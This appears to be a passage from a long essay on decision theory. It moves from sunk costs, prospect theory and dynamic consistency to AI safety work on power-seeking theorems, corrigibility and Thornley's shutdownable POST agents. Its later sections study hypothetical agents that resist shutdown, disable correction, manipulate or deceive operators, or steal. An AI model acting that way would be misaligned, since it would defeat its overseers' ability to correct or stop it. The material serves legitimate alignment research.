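Suppose instead that the value she puts on completion is 3/16 of what she has spent. After spending 80, completion is worth 15 to her, as before. If she had spent only 40, it would be worth 7.5, and she would stop because the finished bridge would be worth 27.5 to her, less than the 30 needed to finish it. Now suppose that after spending 80 she pays the 30, then learns that the bridge needs another 40. Someone who always adds 15 for completion would stop, because 35 is less than 40. The landowner has now spent 110, so completion is worth about 20.6 to her. That makes the finished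 bridge worth about 40.6, and she pays again.

Past spending can also carry information. Conversable Economist's *Sunk costs why you should pay attention* (2011) describes a model of an investor who may forget her original forecast by the time a project needs more money. If the landowner had forgotten hers, she could infer from having started that she had expected the bridge to be worth at least 110. The forward-looking rule allows this because the 80 is then evidence of the bridge's future value. If she already knows that the value is 20, she learns nothing more about it from the 80.

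### Where losses begin

Suppose someone has 100 and counts losses double. If she started from 90, she is 10 ahead, which counts as +10. If she started from 110, she is 10 behind, which counts as −20. Now offer her a gamble with a four in five chance of winning 10 and a one in five chance of losing 30:

- If she started from 90, the gamble scores 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8. Keeping the 100 scores 10, so she declines.
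- If she started from 110, the gamble scores 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 80 = −16. Keeping the 100 scores −20, so she accepts.

Her wealth and her options are the same in both cases. No utility over final wealth can make her strictly prefer opposite choices.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the best-known model of this kind, prospect theory, in 1979. In their model, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and people give probabilities distorted weights. The example above uses only the reference point and the extra weight on losses.

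Prospect theory leaves open what the reference point should be when someone expected a change. In 2006 the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that the reference point is what the person recently expected. In their model, total utility is ordinary utility plus a term for gains and losses compared with that expectation. If the person expected a lottery, she compares the result with each possible outcome, weighted by its probability. Suppose losses count twice as much as gains, and she expected an even chance of 90 or 110 units of utility but gets 100. Her gain-loss term is ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, so her total utility is 95 if that term has the same weight as ordinary utility.

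In this model, plans matter because people base their expectations on what they intend to do. Suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at 60, counts losses double, and compares shoes and money separately. If she set out to buy the shoes, leaving without them is a loss of 60, which counts as −120, and keeping the price p is a gain of p. Buying gives 60 − p and leaving gives p − 120, so she buys at any price up to 90. If she set out not to buy, buying gives 60 − p, plus a gain of 60 for the shoes and a loss of p that counts as −2p, so she buys only at a price of 40 or less.

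At a price of 80, the shopper will carry out whichever plan she arrives with. She ends up with −20 if she planned to buy and 0 if she didn't. Buying is the worse plan by her own measure, but once she is in the shop expecting to buy, changing her mind would give her −40. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person who foresees this chooses the best plan among those she would carry out.

Whether the shopper breaks the forward-looking rule depends on what the gain-loss term represents. If it measures disappointment she will feel on the way home, the rule lets her act to avoid it, because the feeling is still to come. If she would feel nothing and simply refuses to end up below where she expected to be, she breaks the rule, because her past expectation itself is affecting her choice. Her choice in the shop doesn't show which is true, because it is the same in both cases.

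### The mother who tosses only once

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has a sweet to give to one of her children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. Suppose she tosses and the first child wins. If tossing was better than handing the sweet to a child, why not toss again?

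Suppose the mother scores a plan by √p + √(1 − p), where p is the first child's chance of getting the sweet. The square roots reflect Bradley and Stefánsson's suggestion, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, that a half chance of something may be worth more than half as much as having it. Giving the sweet to one child scores 1, and a fair toss scores about 1.41. If she applies the formula again after each toss, she will always prefer another toss, so neither child will ever get the sweet.

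Bradley and Stefánsson answer that she should look at the chances over the whole procedure. If she tosses again only when the first child wins, that child's overall chance is ¼ and the second child's is ¾. This policy scores about 1.37, which is worse than keeping to the first result. They also mention another possible reason to keep to it, that the winner now has a right to the sweet.

The calculation assumes that the mother would have kept to the result if the second child had won. If she instead tosses a second time whoever wins the first toss, each child still has an overall chance of ½ and she again scores 1.41. The only objection to her policy is then the extra trouble, unless the first winner has a right to the sweet that rules out a second toss.

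She should also refuse to see how the coin landed until she has decided which child gets heads, because once she has seen it, she can no longer use that toss to give both children a chance. Critics often treat aversion to free information as a sign of irrationality, but Bradley and Stefánsson reply that it follows from caring about chances, so using it against her assumes what the critics need to prove.

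### How Hammond derives expected utility

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that an agent who follows a strict form of the forward-looking rule must satisfy the independence axiom, which the mother violates. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the argument. He represents choices over time as decision trees, with points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides, and a consequence at the end of each path. He makes three assumptions:

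- Unrestricted domain: the agent has a way of choosing in every possible finite tree.
- Consistency: at any point in a tree, she chooses as she would if the tree began there.
- Consequentialism: if two trees offer the same lotteries over consequences, she ends up with the same lotteries in both, however the trees arrange the choices.

Suppose she would choose A over B. In one tree, chance either gives her C or brings her to a choice between A and B. Consistency requires her to take A there, so the tree gives her a mixture of A and C, although a mixture of B and C was available. In a second tree, she chooses between those two mixtures at the start. This tree offers the same lotteries, so consequentialism requires her to choose the mixture of A and C again. Mixing A and B with C hasn't changed her preference, as independence requires.

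In the mother's case, let A be giving the sweet to the first child, let B be giving it to the second, and let C be the same as A. She is indifferent between A and B, so she must also be indifferent between A and an even mixture of B and A, which is the coin toss.

Hammond also derives completeness and transitivity. Completeness follows almost directly from his requirement that some action be recommended at every choice point, and Thornley's objection about the album and the egg applies to this step too. Expected utility also requires continuity. Someone who always maximises the chance of the best consequence, and uses the chance of the second best only to break ties, satisfies Hammond's three assumptions, but no utility function represents her preferences.

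The landowner who hates waste can satisfy all of Hammond's assumptions. Hammond lets the consequence at the end of a path include everything relevant that happened along it, so "finished, after spending 110" and "abandoned, after spending 80" can be two separate consequences. The landowner then maximises expected utility over histories, and the argument gives her no reason to stop building. It would count against her only if we first left past spending out of the consequences.

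Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if consequences may include everything, and says it means something only once we fix what they may include. He would rather debate which consequences matter. Likewise, he says that if it matters whether someone keeps an earlier resolution, the consequences should include whether she kept it. The mother could also count "won in a fair toss" as part of the consequence.

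### Machina and risks already borne

Someone who rejects independence and won't enlarge the consequences seems to be open to exploitation. The person in the Allais example would rather have $2,500 on 33 tickets out of 100 than $2,400 on 34. Suppose the draw happens in two stages, and she first learns whether her ticket is one of the 34. If it is, she can choose between $2,400 for sure and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. At that point she prefers the sure $2,400.

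Suppose she starts with a claim to 2,400 dollars on the 34 tickets. Before the draw, she pays a dealer one dollar to exchange it for 2,500 on 33 of them. If her ticket is one of the 34, she pays him another dollar to change back. She has then paid two dollars to end up with the 2,400 she could have had anyway. If her ticket isn't one of the 34, she has paid one dollar for nothing. (If she would prefer the gamble after the first stage, the dealer can use the other Allais choice instead, in which the remaining 66 tickets pay 2,400.)

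Machina replies that this assumes she forgets the risks she has run. Before the draw, she faced a 66% chance of getting nothing. He compares that past risk to something she has consumed, which may still affect what she wants next. After the first stage, she should therefore compare the two complete lotteries, 2,500 on 33 tickets and 2,400 on 34. She still prefers the first, so she keeps it, and the dealer gets only one dollar, for an exchange she was glad to make.

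This works as a defence against the dealer. At every point she keeps her original preferences over the whole tree, so she never wants to abandon her plan. Machina rejects Hammond's consistency assumption. Hammond calls the assumption almost tautological because, he argues, the person really faces only the rest of the tree.

An opponent of Machina's theory can deny that a risk still matters once it has passed without happening. Suppose two people's lottery tickets have each given them a choice between 2,400 for sure and a 33 in 34 chance of 2,500. If their tickets had not led to this choice, one would have got nothing and the other would have got 2,400. Machina's theory allows them to choose differently even if their tastes and current prospects are identical.

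It is also unclear how far back she should look. The draw is part of a longer decision tree that includes the risks she took driving that morning and every gamble since childhood. If all of these count, she has to remember a lifetime of risks to decide about a lottery ticket. If only some count, she needs a reason to include the first stage of the draw but not the drive.

### Sticking to the plan

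The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different answer, resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out because it is her plan. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (McClennen 1990) argues that the usual foundations of expected utility no longer hold once one weakens the conditions on choice over time so that they don't conflict. McClennen later described the aim of resolute choice as letting people coordinate with their future selves.

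The table compares four ways of dealing with the dealer. Bradley and Stefánsson call the first agent myopic and the second sophisticated.

| How she chooses | Does she pay before the draw? | Does she pay again if her ticket is one of the 34? |
|---|---|---|
| Myopically, taking what looks best each time | Yes | Yes, and ends up where she began |
| Sophisticatedly, by predicting her later choices | No, because she would only change back | She has nothing to change back |
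| With Machina's preferences | Yes | No, because she still prefers the gamble |
| Resolutely | Yes | No, because she planned to keep the gamble |

The sophisticated agent loses nothing to the dealer, but she ends up with 2,400 on 34 tickets when she would have preferred 2,500 on 33. McClennen's supporters count this as a failure. The agent's defenders can answer that a plan she wouldn't carry out was never available to her.

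Resolute choice looks most attractive when temptation repeats. It would keep someone who always means to start work tomorrow from playing forever. But on the second day, she again thinks one more day of play would be best. According to resolute choice, she should work anyway because she benefits from the policy. An opponent can agree that she benefits and still deny that this makes it rational to follow the policy on a day when breaking it would be better by her present preferences.

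In the case of fairness, Bradley and Stefánsson try to avoid this difficulty by giving the agent a present reason to follow through. In their example, someone can give a whole treat to one child, or toss a coin between two others and lose some of the treat, say 5 per cent, in the process. By the square-root formula, the toss scores 0.95 × 1.41 ≈ 1.34 and giving the treat to the first child scores 1. But once the coin has landed, the winner will get only 0.95 of a treat, and the first child could still have a whole one.

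They argue that breaking the plan now would destroy a benefit that both of the other children received, namely a fair chance, so following through is best even after the toss. This argument works only if a later decision can take away the value of a chance. An opponent could say that whether the toss gave the children a real chance depended on how likely the person was at the time to keep her word, and that nothing she does afterwards can change that.

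There is less reason to stick to some plans than to others. In a version of a case Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, a ball is drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know the chance of red is one third. They would also rather bet on "black or green" than on "red or green", because they know the chance of "black or green" is two thirds. If they then learn that the ball isn't green, both choices become a choice between red and black. A forward-looking person must choose the same colour in both, and so must abandon at least one of the original plans.

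Here Bradley and Stefánsson don't recommend sticking to the plan. Before the news, the chance of red was one third. After it, the chance could be anything from one third, if all 60 other balls are black, to certainty, if they are all green, so red no longer has the known odds that made it attractive. Bradley and Stefánsson give up a different assumption, that people should value a plan with news arriving along the way exactly as they would the same bet made all at once.

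*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) disputes the general charge that people who violate independence do badly by their own standards. It argues that if someone values having a certain kind of prospect for its own sake, the way she chooses over time doesn't show that she has failed by those standards. The mother is such a person, since a fair chance is one of the things she wants for her children. Someone who violates independence only because she miscalculates probabilities can't use this defence.

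### Can later success redeem earlier effort?

In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a way of honouring sunk costs that doesn't depend on chance. He holds that what we do now can change the significance of what people did before. If others have made significant sacrifices for something valuable, he says, one might prefer that "their sacrifices not be in vain" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?*, 2004).

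Suppose volunteers gave years of their lives to the landowner's bridge and then died. She can't change what they did, but her choice still determines whether they helped to build a bridge or wasted their time. If it is worth more than 10 to her that their work wasn't wasted, she should finish. Like the musician who wants to have played the whole song, she has a consistent preference over histories.

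One can reject Kelly's premise by denying that it is reasonable to care about the significance of past events. But the expected-utility axioms don't support that denial, since they don't restrict what a person cares about. A less sweeping reply is that redemption requires some success. In *Sunk Costs*, a response to Kelly on the blog Crooked Timber, Brian (2004) mentions a baseball team that kept playing a man long after he had shown he wouldn't justify his five-million-dollar salary. Another bad game doesn't make the salary well spent. Likewise, if nobody will ever cross the landowner's bridge, completing it may only add her own 30 to the waste.

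Robert Nozick argued in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that honouring sunk costs can have a more practical benefit by helping people keep their resolutions. Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of buying a concert ticket on Friday to make sure of going on Saturday. Suppose the buyer values the concert at 20 and on Friday puts the effort of going at 12, so going scores 8. On Saturday she is tired and puts the effort at 25, so going scores −5. If wasting the ticket would bother her by 10, staying home scores −10, so she goes. The same tendency can convince a friend that she will turn up.

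Steele (1996) defends the economists' rule against Nozick, arguing that only avoidable costs should count in a decision, and that these always lie in the future. One can accept that the tendency to honour sunk costs is useful and still say that on Saturday the ticket money is gone whatever she does. She could also get the same result without honouring sunk costs, by promising to pay the friend 10 if she stays at home. She can still avoid this penalty on Saturday, so it gives even a forward-looking person a reason to go.

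Doody (2019) suggests a social reason for honoring sunk costs. We want others to be able to tell a story about us in which our past choices make sense, partly because people want reliable partners. A landowner who abandons a half-built bridge shows others that she would have done better never to start it. Finishing it leaves her another 10 worse off overall but makes the mistake harder to see. If she finishes it because she cares about her future reputation, she is still following the forward-looking rule.

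Concern for one's own reputation can't explain every case, because people also honour sunk costs that someone else incurred. Olivola (2018) found this in eight experiments with 6,076 participants. The effect didn't depend on how close participants were to the person who had incurred the cost, or on whether that person would see them honour it. Kelly's preference that other people's sacrifices not be in vain fits these results better, but they don't show whether participants had that preference or whether the costs they honoured were worth redeeming.

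## Does caring only about future states make an agent keep its options open and resist correction?

A forward-looking landowner abandons her bridge once finishing it costs more than it is worth. But an agent that looks only ahead may be less willing to let other people stop its work, because whatever future it wants, it can usually do more to bring it about while it is still running. Staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open are useful for many different goals, a pattern known as instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Alexander Turner found a way to measure it, and his results depend on whether utility is defined over states, observations or actions.

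### Counting relabelled goals

Turner takes a utility function, reassigns its values to the outcomes in every possible order, and counts how many of these variants favour each action. Suppose a visitor can go through a left door, which leads to one room, or a right door, which leads to a choice of two. The rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 to her, in an unknown order. Four of the six possible orders put the best room behind the right door, so two thirds of the variants favour going right.

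If one action leaves a single possible outcome and another leaves N, each of the N + 1 outcomes has the highest value in an equal share of the variants. The second action is therefore at least as good as the first in at least N/(N + 1) of the variants.

In Turner's main example, an agent looks at a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies" and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees, so only one observation history is possible. If it flips pixel 2 first, it can still choose among 10,000 pixels 49 times, which gives 10¹⁹⁶ possible histories. So for any utility function over observation histories, at most one in 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 of its variants rates dying above flipping pixel 2.

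The same argument applies if the agent survives with fewer options. Suppose flipping pixel 1 limited it to two pixels from then on. It would have 2⁴⁹ histories left, about 560 trillion, and roughly one variant in 2 × 10¹⁸¹ would favour flipping pixel 1.

The result no longer holds if utility may also depend on actions. A dead agent can still try to flip pixels, although nothing happens, so there are as many action-observation histories after death as after survival. We can pair each history after death with one after survival and swap their values. This turns every variant that favours survival into one that favours death, and vice versa, so equal numbers of variants favour each.

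To compare this with rewards on states, Turner uses an image of 2 × 2 pixels. The state also shows the time and whether the agent is alive, and the agent stays in its last state forever, so its average reward depends only on that state. Turner counts one possible last state for a dead agent and 16 for a living agent, one for each possible image, so 16/17 of the variants favour survival. But the agent must flip one pixel at every step, so the number of black pixels in the last image is either always even or always odd. A living agent can therefore reach only eight of the images, and the correct share is 8/9.

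| Utility over | Outcomes after death | Outcomes after survival | Variants that favour survival | Turner's ranking of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-observation histories | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | Half, leaving ties aside | None |
| Observation histories | 1 | 4⁴⁹, about 3 × 10²⁹ | All but about 3 in 10³⁰ | Strong |
| States, by average reward | 1 | 8 | 8 in 9 | Moderate |

Turner expects the best policy for a randomly chosen utility function over action-observation histories to look like random twitching, much like the behavior of Shah's robot. The effect is stronger for utility functions over observation histories alone than for those over states, because an agent that can control the images has far more outcomes to choose from if it cares about all 50 than if it cares only about the last.

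The ranking also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If the dead agent's screen showed which pixel it had tried to flip, its observation histories would record its actions, and the tendency to survive would vanish. The tendency also vanishes for utility over states if the agent can see the full state and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. So caring only about future states favours survival only if the state leaves out much of what the agent did.

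Turner extends the count to coherent preferences, meaning those that satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Relabelling the outcomes in such preferences also relabels them in the matching utility function, so the same share of coherent preferences must favour survival. Turner concludes that if the outcomes are observation histories, coherence is some evidence that an agent will try to survive, but if they are action-observation histories, it is no evidence.

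A reader of Turner's essay mentioned a chess experiment with a similar result. Chess programs usually look several moves ahead and score the positions they could reach. The programs in the experiment used random numbers as scores, yet those that looked further ahead still beat those that didn't, because they chose moves that gave their pieces more freedom. The best of 30 random numbers between 0 and 1 is about 0.97 on average, while the best of three is only 0.75. A program seeking the highest score therefore tends to choose positions with many continuations.

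### From variants to real agents

Counting the variants doesn't show how likely each one is. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability, so that simpler goals are more likely. Shah suggested that the result would still hold, because relabelling a goal adds little to its description. Another reader pointed out that specifying one of N relabellings takes about log₂N extra bits. Each relabelling is then only 1/N as likely as the original goal, so all N together are no more likely than the original. Shah withdrew the argument. The tendency may still exist among simple goals, but counting relabellings doesn't establish it.

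Turner himself has made the related point that people write objectives in terms of recognisable features, such as the dots that Pac-Man eats. Most relabellings of such an objective would reward a jumble of unrelated situations, and nobody would write those objectives.

In 2023, Turner added a stronger warning to the essay with the pixel example. He still considered its technical claims correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because real agents don't follow optimal policies and because reward is not the agent's goal. Rewards determine how training adjusts a neural network, and the resulting network may pursue something else or nothing in particular. Turner does think the theorems are informative about an agent that plans with its own utility function.

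*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal policies and considers many ways of making decisions, including "satisficing", which means picking at random among the options that are good enough. Suppose the visitor accepts any room worth at least 2. In two of the six orders, both acceptable rooms are behind the right door, so she goes right. In the other four, there is one behind each door, so she is equally likely to go either way.

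Even if the theorems apply to real agents, there is a large gap between keeping options open and taking over the world. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

- Certain means, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will pursue those means.
- They will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

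Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe depend on the third claim. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The pixel agent harms nobody by staying alive, so we can't infer from its choice whether it would still choose to stay alive if that meant harming people.

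Thorstad also objects that the theorems take almost no account of an AI's designers. He thinks the relevant question is which goals people will actually build into AI, not what would happen if they picked one without judgement. He adds that designers may be able to remove some of the threats with simple technical fixes. He cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that if we assume little about the designers, we can expect agents to pursue only a few things: keeping their options open, keeping their present goals and leaving less to chance.

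His remaining objections are that the models use simple reinforcement learning to represent an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, and that they give this agent little or no moral understanding or motivation. The objection about reinforcement learning is weaker against the pixel example, where the result depends on which outcomes the agent can reach and not on how it thinks. The objection about morality is harder to answer by counting, because an agent's moral concerns would be part of its utility function, and we would need to know how likely it is to have them.

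None of this refutes the weaker conclusion that an agent with goals for the future usually has some reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad's robber is deterred by other things he values, so the question for designers is what an agent would have to value to accept correction.

### Correcting a robot in three rooms

Byrnes argued in 2021 that an agent whose preferences are purely about future states will resist shutdown and any change to its goals. By this he meant an agent that cares about what happens while it carries out its plan only as a means to those future states. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the year 3000 expects there to be fewer if people switch it off today or change what it wants. An agent that cares about both the year 3000 and the year 4000 will resist for the same reason.

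Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them into doing so. Turner's *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* gives a small example in which a robot has ten steps and only its final state has value. At the start, the robot can disable correction and then go to any of three rooms, A, B or C. If it leaves correction enabled, its operators replace its policy with one that takes it to a room of their choice.

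Suppose the operators choose room C. If utility depends only on the room, the robot has a reason to disable correction unless C is the best room or ties for best. If every room has a different value, C is best in one third of the relabellings. If the state also records whether the operators corrected the robot, there are four possible endings, and the corrected ending is best in a quarter of the relabellings. The share of relabellings that favour correction falls towards zero as the number of rooms grows.

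Now suppose we want the robot to accept whichever room they choose. Then each room must be at least as good as the other two, so A, B and C must all have the same value. The robot no longer cares where it goes, and even then it is only indifferent to correction.

If the final state records corrections, we can give every corrected ending a higher value than every uncorrected one. The robot will then always accept correction. But if the operators don't plan to correct it, the robot will manipulate them into correcting it.

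A reader suggested separating endings where the operators left the robot alone from endings where it disabled correction. Suppose the first kind is worth 2, the second is worth 0, and endings where the operators corrected the robot are worth 1. The robot now accepts correction and doesn't provoke it. It still has a reason to talk the operators out of a correction they want to make, because that raises its utility from 1 to 2. The reader's own version gives left-alone and corrected endings equal value, which removes this reason but gives manipulation the same utility as honesty.

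The reader also described a robot that manipulates its operators and then erases their memory of it. If the final state is the same as it would have been without the manipulation, any utility function over final states assigns the same utility in both cases. This approach works only to the extent that the state contains a record of what the robot did.

Another reader's example shows the difficulty even more simply. A robot in a hallway should go right when a switch is set to R and left when it is set to L. Let u(1, R) be the value of being at position 1 with the switch at R, and so on, with position 2 to the right of position 1. The robot should prefer to move right under R and left under L, so

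u(2, R) > u(1, R) and u(1, L) > u(2, L).

It shouldn't mind when someone flips the switch, so u(1, R) = u(1, L) and u(2, R) = u(2, L). Together these give

u(2, R) > u(1, R) = u(1, L) > u(2, L) = u(2, R),

which is impossible. The robot can follow the switch and have a consistent utility function, but then it will sometimes want to control the switch.

### Adding preferences about conduct

Turner's proofs concern final-state utility, but in discussing his example he gave a utility function over action-observation histories that avoids most of the problem. A history is worth 0 if the robot disables correction, and otherwise has a positive value that depends on where the robot ends up. The robot then accepts any correction and gains nothing from correction in itself, although manipulation can still tie for the best option. Turner called this solution hacky because it just forbids the bad action.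 If the robot could also avoid correction by locking the door, we would have to forbid that separately.

Byrnes makes a broader proposal, in which the AI would score each plan by how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control", and combine the two scores. A plan to disable the off switch, or to build a successor that nobody could correct, would score badly on the second. Byrnes compares this second idea to going to a football game, which includes what people do on the way and during the game as well as the situation afterwards.

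If the AI adds the scores together, enough paperclips can make up for a small loss of human control. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks the scores in strict order of priority instead. The agent has five separate utility functions, for deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The task reward has an upper limit, so if the other four have large enough weights, success at the task can't make up for a violation. Nayebi claims this is the first complete formal solution to the off-switch game, a simple model of a human who may want to switch off a machine.

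*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) instead proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version without making the agent perform worse. The method uses predictions of how much reward the agent would get if it could prevent an update without giving anything up.

Byrnes had suggested that earlier research failed because it considered only preferences about future states. A reader replied that some of that research already used whole histories. In one paper, utility depends on the agent's first action, what it then observes and its second action, which is everything that happens in the paper's scenario. Byrnes agreed to reword his claim. Another critic complained that he had given no formula for "the humans will remain in control", even in a toy environment. Byrnes answered that he was only rebutting the view that such approaches are bound to fail, and that he had since become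 somewhat more sceptical of this one.

A more basic objection is that preferences about histories are still preferences about consequences. An agent that wants a history in which people stay in control can plan to bring it about. If it expects its replacement to seize power, it may refuse to let people switch it off today, because refusing would leave people with more control overall.

A conduct preference against blocking the current shutdown avoids that reasoning. It gives the agent a reason not to interfere even when interfering would lead to a better history by the agent's other standards. But the designer has to specify which actions count as interfering, as in Turner's example of the locked door.

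### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The robot in the hallway had to be exactly indifferent to the position of the switch. Such indifference is fragile, because an agent that is indifferent between shutdown today and shutdown tomorrow will resist shutdown today if it expects one extra paperclip tomorrow. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) instead proposes a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that remains when one option gets slightly better, as when an extra dollar didn't settle the choice between the egg and the album.

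In his proposal, a trajectory is a possible "life" of the agent, meaning its sequence of states and actions up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent should have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. It has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

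Thornley defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. If it wants paperclips, it always chooses two paperclips over one when both lives last one step, but it chooses at random between a one-step life with two paperclips and a two-step life with a thousand.

POST doesn't require preferences about conduct. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent may care only about the number of paperclips at the end. POST also doesn't require anyone to specify what people want or what counts as resisting shutdown, which is why Thornley thinks it would be easier to train than a direct aversion to resisting.

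A real agent doesn't choose the length of its trajectory with certainty, so Thornley extends POST to lotteries. Two lotteries are "same-length" if they give positive probability to the same set of lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown after one step can be same-length with one that has a 99 per cent chance. Together with three further consistency conditions, POST implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

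Thornley argues that such an agent won't resist shutdown at random, because resisting and allowing shutdown are same-length lotteries for any competent agent. A competent agent wouldn't give any length a probability of zero, since it could then never change its mind about that length, whatever evidence it saw.

He also assumes that an agent with no preference between several results won't give anything up to change their probabilities. For example, if an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel and you have no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to make one of them more likely.

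Thornley derives a result called Neutrality. Suppose lotteries X and Y give the agent's life the same possible lengths. If X is at least as good as Y for each length and better for at least one, the agent always chooses X. The proof divides each lottery into parts by length. The agent has no preference between the different parts of X, because their lengths differ. Moving from X to Y changes the probabilities of the lengths, makes at least one part worse and makes none better. By choosing Y, the agent would therefore accept a worse part just to shift probability between results it has no preference between, and by assumption it won't do that.

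In Thornley's main example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown, or spend a paperclip on making an early shutdown less likely.

| | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

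An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it allows shutdown.

The general conclusion depends on two more premises. The first is that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. The second is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is no worse at any length and better at some length. Thornley thinks the second premise is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goal.

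An agent might block shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the off switch, so Thornley suggests having several switches. The agent might also build other agents that aren't neutral. Thornley replies that it would be easier for the agent to copy itself, and that the copies would be neutral.

### What a neutral agent would do

Neutrality doesn't determine whether an agent should take 1 dollar at the first step or invest it and get 3 dollars at the second, because investing is worse if the agent runs for one step and better if it runs for two. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utilities for each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

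Adding utilities across lengths requires a common scale. Thornley would set it by training the agent to be indifferent between certain lotteries. For example, one lottery gives an even chance of a short life with 1 dollar or a long life with nothing, and the other gives an even chance of a short life with nothing or a long life with 1 dollar. The proof also needs transitivity and a weak form of independence. The resulting agent behaves as if it couldn't affect when shutdown comes. It still avoids traffic, because "shutdown" means receiving a particular signal, and a car accident doesn't count.

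Acting this way can be reckless. Suppose the agent can earn 1 dollar for its user honestly or steal 2, and will earn another 100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing makes shutdown 99 per cent likely, while honest work makes it 1 per cent likely. The user can expect 100 dollars from honest work and 3 from theft. But for any given length of time the agent runs, theft earns 1 dollar more, so the agent steals. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing. This works for a theft of 2 dollars, but shutting down the agent afterwards can't undo some kinds of harm.

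The agent might also take its survival as evidence of its power. Suppose it expects to make 10 paperclips at the second step if it resists and survives, while the other numbers stay as in the table. Resisting then gives 0 and 10, and allowing gives 1 and 3. Neutrality no longer settles the choice, and Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4 if paperclips count equally at both lengths. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer a token effort, which in his example raises its chance of surviving from 10 to 10.01 per cent. His reply depends on how real agents would interpret their survival, which the premises don't determine.

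A third problem involves planning ahead. Suppose an agent earns 2 dollars in its first two steps, and then a coin determines what happens:

- If it lands heads, the agent runs for a third step and earns nothing more.
- If it lands tails, the agent has only a 20 per cent chance of running for a third step, in which it would earn 3 dollars.

The three-step lives average 2.50 dollars in total. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that would raise its chance of surviving after tails to 80 per cent. That would raise the three-step average to 3.33 dollars and leave the two-step total at 2 dollars. If the robot is free, the agent builds it. Thornley points out that it wouldn't build a robot that cost 1 dollar, because it would pay that dollar in both two-step and three-step lives. By the same calculation, though, it would still build one that cost less than about 42 cents. He expects the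 cheapest arrangements to be obvious enough for people to notice.

If the agent waits until it has seen tails, it won't give up anything to resist. Its preference between the same options reverses when we mix each with the result of heads, so it violates independence, which Thornley accepts. Like the courier firm with its limit on accidents, the agent may want to bind itself in advance to something it would later refuse to do.

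The agent also violates completeness, so a dealer might try to money-pump it. Thornley's answer is resolute choice, in which the agent keeps to its plans. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from money pumps, that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom and that sufficiently advanced AI will satisfy it. Critics say resolute choice is irrational, but Thornley argues that even if they are right, it doesn't matter as long as people can train the agent to choose this way.

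## Does strong optimisation select for goals about future states?

Thornley's proposal works only if people can train an agent to have preferences of an unusual kind. Many AI safety researchers expect training to push agents another way, towards caring about little except how the future turns out. In a discussion under Shah's essay on coherence, Byrnes divides their argument into a premise and an inference:

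- Premise: outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
- Inference: if outcomes are what matters to an agent, then a highly competent one will behave like a consistent maximiser, gathering resources and resisting correction.

Byrnes uses "outcomes" to mean future states of the world, which is narrower than its meaning in the expected-utility theorem. He reads Shah as saying only that the inference is useless without the premise. For example, an agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random. The more competent it is, the more reliably it will do that, and it will never gather resources.

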